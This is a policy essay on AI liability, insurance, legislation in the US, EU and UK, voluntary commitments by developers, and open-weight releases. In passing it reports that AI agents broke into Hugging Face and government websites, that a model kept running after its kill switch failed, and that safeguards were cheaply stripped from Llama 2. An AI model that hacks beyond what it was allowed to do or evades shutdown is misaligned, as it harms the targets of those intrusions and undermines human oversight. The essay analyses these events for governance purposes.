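| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The safeguard pays for itself only once the cover reaches $200 billion. For comparison, US nuclear insurance under the Price-Anderson Act provides roughly $16 billion for an accident.

That system is the model for *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), in which Cristian Trout proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable, up to a cap, for a defined class of catastrophes. The cap would be well above what the developer could pay by itself, and insurance would be compulsory. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers, which would reduce litigation and keep premiums affordable. The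 cap makes the risk insurable but leaves the developer with no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount.

Insurers may not be able to set sensible premiums. The panellists in Keith's report pointed out that AI is changing quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Car insurers can predict their costs because most crashes are independent, but a single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance Europe, the trade body for European insurers, has opposed compulsory cover for AI partly because there is too little claims data.

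In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing insurance policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. This is good for victims, but if insurers haven't priced the risk separately, a careful developer pays no less for coverage than a careless one.

Minimum capital rules would instead require a developer to keep money in reserve. To make the example firm buy the safeguard, the reserve would have to be $200 billion, ten times everything the firm owns. Almost no developer could enter the market if it had to hold that much.

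In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. In the example, $980 million of expected harm goes unpaid. If the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger, a court could make up the difference by adding $9.8 billion to the damages for that accident. The firm could barely pay that amount, and it could not pay the $98 billion needed if the chance were 1 in 100.

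The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, the extra $9.8 billion would be 980 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

### What NTIA heard in 2023

NTIA asked about liability in its April 2023 request for comment on AI accountability, which drew more than 1,400 responses, according to NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*. Many commenters wanted clearer rules, but they disagreed about what the rules should be. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of that report, quotes both Google DeepMind and Public Knowledge asking for clarity about who is liable.

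Anthropic warned that making developers "solely responsible for all potential harms" could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells general tools to businesses, said its customers were responsible for how they used those tools. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted developers, providers and users to share legal responsibility, and cited the principle that polluters should pay.

Several groups wanted to place liability on whoever could best prevent the harm. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle much, because customers and developers can each say that the other was in the better position. Salesforce's customers, for example, know how they use a tool, while the tool's developer knows how it was trained.

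The Center for Democracy & Technology emphasized that people face a more basic obstacle because they may not know that an AI system played a part in a decision against them. Attorneys general from 23 states and territories asked for disclosures about high-risk systems. These comments support the reporting rules described earlier, because victims could use the same information in court.

NTIA didn't choose between these positions. It called the question of how liability should work "largely beyond the scope" of its report and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to answer it over time.

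### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets stated conditions. Few of NTIA's respondents in 2023 discussed the idea, and Senator Dick Durbin opposed any exemption for developers.

In their comments on open weights a year later, Garcia and colleagues proposed a voluntary certification scheme for open models. A developer could submit its model for testing before release. If the model passed, the developer would have met its duty of care and would face only the lenient rules that apply to traditional software. Developers who skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

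This is a clever compromise because it gives open developers a reason to test their models without making them get permission to publish. Its main weakness is that certification covers the model as released, and anyone can then remove the safeguards, so the tests would have to include attempts to remove them. Volunteers might also find certification too expensive, and strict liability would frighten them without compensating victims, since most have little money.

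Ball's proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more generous to developers. Those that joined a private oversight system would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when users misuse their models. They could still face claims over their own use of a model, and under consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. He also suggests a weaker version, in which courts would presume the developer wasn't liable but claimants could rebut the presumption.

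The weaker version, a presumption, seems better because it would still reward developers for taking part while letting a court correct the worst mistakes. Under the full safe harbour, a victim could not recover damages even if the private overseer had missed an obvious danger.

### The European Union's abandoned directive

The European Commission consulted on liability for AI between October 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organizations and academics strongly supported easing the burden of proof, and also favoured strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, especially smaller ones, were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, but they opposed reversing it completely.

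The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that was close to the businesses' position. It contained two main measures:

- **Disclosure:** a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence. If the company refused, the court could presume that it had broken the relevant duty.
- **Causation:** if the claimant proved that the company was at fault, that the AI's output had caused the damage, and that the fault had probably influenced the output, the court would presume a link between the fault and the output. The company could try to rebut this.

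Strict liability and compulsory insurance were left for a later review. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, objected that victims would still have to prove fault. The criticism was fair because proving fault is often the hardest part of a case.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. By then, legislators had adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order disclosure, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technical evidence makes it excessively difficult to prove.

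European consumers therefore gained something from the wider debate, even though the AI directive failed. But the new law covers only harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to private property, so a company that loses money in a cyberattack has to rely on national law. The new law also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, whereas Public Knowledge would make the developer of an untested open model strictly liable.

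### SB 1047

In California, the dispute was over whether developers should have to prevent catastrophes or only pay for them. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire auditors and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". These included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

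The bill didn't impose strict liability or let victims sue under it; the state attorney general would have enforced it. Ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the bill's main effect on liability would have been to spell out what care meant for a frontier developer.

Open-source developers and Meta feared that the original developer would be blamed for what other people did with its model's weights. Amendments made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result, and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to consider the risk that someone would do so.

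Anthropic wanted the state to focus on penalizing companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. The legislature partly agreed and limited civil penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed the bill and preferred federal rules.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. This criticism of the bill's scope applies equally to the compute threshold in SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms.

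### The British review

Respondents to the UK government's 2023 white paper also disagreed about who should be liable. Just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability, and about a quarter said new legislation and powers would be necessary, according to Out-Law's *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*.

After asking legal experts to review the law, the government reported in 2024 that it could be hard to hold developers to account for some of the risks their models create, while businesses that used AI might be "on the hook" for risks they couldn't understand or control. It thought this might be discouraging businesses from adopting AI. Businesses that use AI therefore have a commercial reason to want developers to bear more of the liability. At the time, however, the government had no plans for a special AI liability law.

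### The courts test existing law

American judges have begun to decide some of these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. OpenAI now argues in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT isn't a product at all.

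*St. Clair v. X.AI* tests who should be liable when users misuse a model. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), the claimant sued only the developer over sexualized images of her that a chatbot made at users' request. Her claims include defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

States can avoid some of the difficulties that individual victims face, because a state that sues for deceptive marketing usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's injury. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, claiming that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in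 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also count five new private complaints from that week.

These cases will help establish whether a model is a product and how far developers must anticipate misuse. They are less useful as a test of liability for catastrophes, because most concern harm to one or a few people, which a large developer can afford to pay for, and because the users' conversations with the chatbot provide much of the evidence.

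### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Developers could not use their terms of service to make users waive these rights. A deployer that had not modified or misused the system could usually leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach.

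The act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed. That would help existing victims, but it can't deter anything developers have already done.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 goes further in some respects. Claimants would not have to show a safer alternative if a design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either. This protects victims if either company is bankrupt, but a deployer with a small share of the blame might have to pay for everything.

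Attention turned to AI agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, in July 2026. Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards when they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Criminal penalties could deter executives even when the company can't pay. They could also discourage developers from testing for hacking skills, because a test result would be evidence of what the company knew. The "had reason to know" standard reduces that problem, because a developer that didn't test could still be liable.

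Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That would help the bystanders existing law serves worst, such as a company attacked by an AI agent it never used.

### Can liability replace rules before release?

In 1984, the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when the people creating a risk understand it better than regulators do. Regulation works better when those people couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability, but they could not pay for the harm from an engineered pandemic, and investigators might never trace one to a particular model.

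Whether liability is enough depends on the size of the harm. It may be enough for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the victims can sue, the developer can pay, and a regulator would struggle to write rules for every conversation. For catastrophes, liability can only supplement rules that apply before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering such a combination in September 2026, with a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models.

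Combining the two has a drawback, because if claimants can use a developer's safety reports against it, its lawyers will want those reports to be vague. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which developers receive immunity in return for audits and disclosure. But immunity would remove the pressure to do more than the auditors ask. A narrower rule could protect developers from liability merely for disclosing a danger, while keeping them liable for ignoring it.

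## Are voluntary commitments enough?

Congress and the courts can take years to settle who pays when a model causes harm. Developers can make voluntary commitments much faster, so governments that wanted quick results in 2023 asked for them. The UK still relies on them almost entirely for frontier models. The value of a commitment depends largely on what the company would lose by breaking it.

### How a promise can bind

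Publicity is the simplest pressure. A company that publicly promises to test its models gives journalists, customers and its own employees something to check, and it may lose business or staff if they catch it cheating. This works only if somebody finds out. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise when

cost of keeping the promise < chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose four weeks of testing would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales, and being caught skipping the tests would cost it $500 million. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, the expected loss is $100 million and the company skips the tests. If an auditor raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss rises to $300 million and the company runs them. Real companies also employ people who care about safety for its own sake, but outsiders can't tell how much influence those people will have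 when a rival is about to release a better model.

A government can also write a promise into its contracts. If a contract requires that an independent laboratory has tested the model, a developer that skipped the test can lose the sale or owe damages. But this affects only developers that want to sell to the government, and the requirement may cover only the version the government buys.

Consumer-protection law can turn some promises into legal duties without any new statute. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Precise promises are the easiest to enforce. If a developer says that an outside laboratory tests whether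 each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, an investigator can find out whether that is true. A vague claim such as "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it. The law against deception also does little to constrain a company that never made a promise, or that openly withdrew it before acting against it.

Finally, companies may keep their promises because they want to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. That gives a government some influence as long as companies believe it will legislate.

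### Did companies keep their promises of 2023?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. They promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognize AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

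Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

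These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A developer might guard its weights well and, for good reason, say little about how. Some signatories, such as Adobe and the data-labelling company Scale AI, were not leading developers of frontier models, so several of the commitments suited them badly. The low score for security is therefore weak evidence that companies broke that commitment, but much better evidence that the public couldn't tell whether they had kept it, so publicity put little pressure on them to do so. Wang and her colleagues drew a similar conclusion and recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that outsiders can verify.

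#### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic, by contrast, changed the promise itself. In its first safety policy, published in 2023, the company pledged to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

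One reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, a less careful one may end up with the most advanced model. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge for close races, where it was most valuable because a developer would lose a lot by stopping and be most tempted to continue.

The law could have done little about Anthropic's change. Anthropic announced it, so it would be hard to accuse the company of deception. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but they may rewrite one if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

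A joint promise by all the leading developers would reduce the fear of losing to a rival. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could find the same danger and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its promise.

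Competition law is an obstacle to closer coordination. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". His suspicion is understandable, because an agreement to delay releases can protect the companies' profits as well as the public. Having an official approve and publish the terms would reduce that danger, but it would also bring the arrangement closer to regulation.

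Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thought coordination was unnecessary because developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A later example from OpenAI partly supports him. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs in October 2026 that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", and called this evidence that OpenAI was not racing to the bottom (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*).

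Giving up a flagship product is expensive, so the decision deserves some weight. But OpenAI made it while journalists and politicians were watching the company unusually closely. Fladgate recounts that, in the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. We can't infer from this episode what OpenAI would have done with the same test results in a month with less scrutiny, when few people outside the company would have known about them.

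A developer's sincere promise to shut down a dangerous model may not be enough, because the shutdown equipment can fail. On 20 September, an automated kill switch didn't work, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 has two names. News reports called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The reported promises match, so these are almost certainly the same document. Under the Joint Commitment, each company promises to:

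1. set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that those controls work
3. hire an external auditor to evaluate how well it has carried out the first two promises
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the internal team and review the auditor's reports.

Most of the 2023 promises were about particular activities, such as testing or security, while these four are mostly about how a company supervises itself. The third also adds the outside check that was largely missing before.

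The Cato Institute sees several advantages in this approach. A company can change its controls as the technology changes, without waiting for an agency to revise a rule. It can choose its own auditor, which avoids the delays that government licensing of auditors could cause. The auditor may also find a faulty process before anyone gets hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit reports could help a court distinguish a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of the time and was unlucky.

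Supporters also argue that the FTC could punish a company that broke its public promises. That seems plausible for some of the four promises. An investigator could establish in a day whether a company has an external auditor. The promise of "robust" controls, which the auditor is supposed to check, would be much harder to enforce. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a set of controls is robust, and the company would only need to show that its description wasn't misleading.

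The four promises the Cato Institute describes do not include publishing the auditor's findings. The reports go to a committee of the company's board. Independent directors may press managers to fix a problem, but they also have a duty to the company, and a damaging report could reduce its value. Publishing a summary would let customers and competitors apply some pressure too.

The Cato Institute broadly supports the Joint Commitment but raises several objections. A new developer that hasn't signed has promised nothing. Courts might treat the four promises as the standard of care for the whole industry, but only after someone sues. Smaller companies had no part in writing rules that might later apply to them.

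It is also unclear what the government may do to a company that falls short. It might fine the company or, as with Fable 5, use export controls to take a product off the market. The signatories don't know whether a good audit would protect them from either. The Cato Institute worries that this leaves officials free to punish companies with little justification, and it cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning.

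Although it is voluntary, the Joint Commitment might leave companies less free than a statute would, because a statute would normally list the penalties and give companies a way to contest them. The agreement places only modest demands on developers and hardly any limits on the government. It could still be a useful first step if the auditors are good, since Congress could later make the audits compulsory and define what they cover.

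### Britain's decision to wait

The UK is the best place to see whether voluntary commitments can work over several years, because its government chose them deliberately and said what would make it change course.

The UK government's white paper of March 2023 proposed five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and seek redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, at first without a new law. This made sense for most AI. The medicines regulator knows far more about medical software than a new AI agency would, and the same program may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

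General-purpose models fit this approach less well. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, and each sector's regulator can deal only with the uses in its own sector. If the model can also help someone design a pathogen, that danger comes from the model itself, and no sector regulator had clear responsibility for its developer.

Many respondents thought foundation models might need an approach of their own. They doubted that compute was a good basis for rules and recommended looking at what models could do and how people used them. There was support for audits and evaluations, which some wanted to make compulsory, but only a few asked for measures such as licensing.

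The UK government accepted much of this diagnosis in its reply of February 2024. It kept the sector-based approach and voluntary measures for developers, but agreed that every country would eventually need some mandatory rules. It also made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose models. Ministers would consider legislation if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
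- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- they were confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

The government sensibly argued for waiting because a law based on a poor understanding of the risks might do little good and be hard to change. But it attached no dates or measurements to its conditions for legislating, and ministers would decide whether those conditions had been met. Companies therefore could not tell how much bad behaviour would lead to a law.

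#### Access to models

Leading developers made their most important voluntary commitment at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when they promised to share their most powerful models with governments. The new AI Safety Institute (AISI) was supposed to test these models before release.

Within months, the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused. Naming them would have made publicity more effective, since a company that refuses in private faces almost no consequences.

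The problem persisted in 2026, when Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. Anthropic is one of the companies most closely associated with safety, and it had supported outside evaluation in its own policy proposals. It could skip the testing because the arrangement was voluntary. A developer may have a good reason to skip a particular test, for instance if a new version differs little from one that AISI has already examined, but under the present system the developer decides whether its reason is good enough.

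### The missing bill

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. By September 2026 the government still hadn't published a consultation on a bill.

Ministers' explanations sounded much like the white paper's. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This is a good answer for most systems, but the MP had asked about the dangerous exceptions.

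Critics had quite different priorities. In a House of Lords debate that January, one speaker complained mainly about the effect on business, saying that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be, which was no way to encourage growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In another Lords debate, in June, a peer noted that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety, and attributed the hesitation to a fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament transcript).

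The January speaker's complaint points to a drawback of using the threat of legislation to enforce promises. The threat works best when companies know what they must do to avoid the law. If the government only repeats that a bill may come someday, careful companies are burdened by the uncertainty, while others may conclude that nothing will happen.

On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether companies had to report such incidents.

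Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. The case matters more widely because a voluntary system depends on good relations between officials and companies. They make it easier for officials to get access to a model, but can also make officials reluctant to criticize the company that provides it.

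Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also called for legislation, but mostly out of concern about discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. Voluntary commitments about catastrophic risks would not help with these problems even if every company kept them.

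### What the companies told Parliament

On 13 October 2026 the Commons business committee questioned AI companies and the officials who deal with them. It had already asked the companies whether they should decide for themselves which models needed independent testing, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

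The companies disagreed about binding rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026):

| Company | Witness | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lord Booth-Smith | Rules should be mandatory; voluntary commitments are not enough |
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon | Some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting; he also supported an international convention |
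| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Did not endorse a mandatory framework; the priority is to work on standards |
| Meta | Rob Sherman | Did not endorse a mandatory framework; welcomed the UK's existing sector regulators |

In 2024 the government named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the supporters of its voluntary approach, but two of the three have since told Parliament that the approach isn't enough.

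Ferguson's suspicion that companies support regulation to keep out competitors could apply here too. But a company that sincerely wants to be careful also has a reason to want binding rules, because they stop its competitors from gaining by being careless. A company can have both motives, and MPs can look at the details of what it supports without working out which motive is stronger. For example, a duty to report incidents costs a small developer little and could embarrass a large one, so it would do little to protect large companies from competition.

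Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith also said how their companies would respond if AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a model. OpenAI would investigate immediately and could stop training or deployment. Anthropic would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports. Both cautioned that other companies sometimes host their models, so the developer may not be able to switch off every copy. Anthropic's promise also leaves the company to decide whether the evidence is convincing.

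Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, said that the institute doesn't certify models and can't stop a company from releasing one that the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, told Wired that the session was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation couldn't be trusted. He was hardly neutral, but the admissions by de Zoete and Little don't depend on his opinions, and they show the system's main weakness more clearly than any critic did.

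The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also heard from four former insiders, including former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, former employees said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. Publicity can't make a company keep its voluntary commitments if the people who know it broke them stay silent.

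### Guardrails for growth

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the current system and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs sit on the committee.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers, who answer to Parliament, should set them, using AISI's technical evidence |
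| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems should give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator should be able to require it |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | The regulator should be able to pause high-risk training and testing |
| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Developers should have to substantiate their claims, and reassess a system after material changes |
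| No compulsory incident reporting | Developers should report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a model | The regulator should be able to delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards before release, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The law should clarify who is responsible along the supply chain and give people routes to redress |
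| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The incident-reporting proposal would improve on California's law, which may not require developers to report a loss of control if nobody is hurt. The power to pause training also goes further than Anthropic's and Hassabis's plans, which focus on release.

The committee thought the UK might need five approaches at once because each has limitations on its own. Targeted laws can deal with known risks but may miss new ones. A general duty to prevent harm would cover new risks, but developers would have to work out what it required. Digital rights would give people protections and remedies, mostly after something had gone wrong. Criminal penalties for misuse would deter only those who expected to be caught. An international convention could cover foreign developers if their governments agreed to it.

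This list is reasonable, but it would require a lot of legislation, and several parts overlap. A developer whose model helped a criminal might face action by the regulator, a case for breach of the general duty and a claim for compensation over the same event. The committee asked ministers to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. Ministers would probably do better to start with access, incident reporting and the power to stop a model, since the other measures depend partly on officials knowing what has happened.

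#### A separate regulator

The committee wanted AISI to remain a technical adviser while a new body enforced the rules. Researchers learn more when a company's engineers speak freely, and engineers may say less to someone who can ban their product. Britain separates the investigation of air accidents from the regulation of airlines partly for this reason.

The separation would only partly help, because the committee also wants AISI's evidence to inform the limits that the regulator enforces. A company that expects its test results to reach the regulator may be just as guarded with AISI, which is why the legal right of access is so important. Separation would also leave both bodies competing with the companies, and with each other, for the same few specialists.

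#### How far could a British law reach?

The committee acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a service off the British market, but it could not stop a training run in California. It would have the most influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

A developer might also respond to regulation by releasing its models later in the UK, or not at all. The committee answered that safeguards would increase trust in AI and therefore its use. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The bottom would give about £120 billion. More importantly, both figures estimate the benefits of AI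 as a whole. They don't show how much of the gain depends on regulation, or how much a delayed release would cost.

### The Prime Minister's reply

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had just received a letter from AISI, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham proposed four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records:

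- people must be able to control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks
- AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne said that these echoed many of his committee's recommendations. They do, but the committee wanted a law, whereas Burnham's main plan was to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. In the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but no bill on frontier models.

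The committee's warning that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home looks well founded. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to sign the compact isn't until November 2027. A British law would not have to wait for Trump's support or the summit, and it could give Burnham a model to offer other countries.

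In cybersecurity, by contrast, the government is passing a bill that will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for companies that neglect security. If an AI agent attacks a water company, the company may therefore have to tell the authorities by the next day, but no British law written for AI requires the developer that lost control of the agent to report it.

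Byrne also raised a problem with relying on independent experts. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Readers of such a report face the same difficulty as readers of a redacted safety framework. When Byrne asked whether developers would go along with the four principles, Burnham said the proposals had come partly from conversations with developers, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

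The government would normally reply to the committee's report within two months, by about 18 January 2027. Burnham's government isn't bound by the conditions that a Conservative government set in 2024, but they are a useful test of whether voluntary commitments are enough. AISI's warning and the escaped agents suggest that existing safeguards are inadequate. The committee has identified targeted measures. Some developers didn't give AISI the access they had promised, and de Zoete has confirmed that his institute has no power to stop a release.

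The remaining condition is that a law must not unduly dampen innovation and competition, and whether it does depends on how Parliament writes it. Compulsory incident reports and access for AISI would cost the largest developers very little compared with what they spend on training. A power to halt training could cost them a great deal, so it needs stronger evidence to justify it. A regulator would first need the reports and access to gather that evidence.

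## Should the release of model weights be restricted?

A government's power to order a model withdrawn is effective only while the developer controls all the copies. In June 2026, Anthropic could disable Claude Fable 5 for everyone because it had never published the weights. If it had published them, people with copies could have kept using the model whatever the government ordered.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and removing its safeguards is cheap. NTIA cites researchers who removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing its performance. Users of closed models also find jailbreaks, which are ways around refusals, but the company running the model can watch for them, block accounts and fix the weakness.

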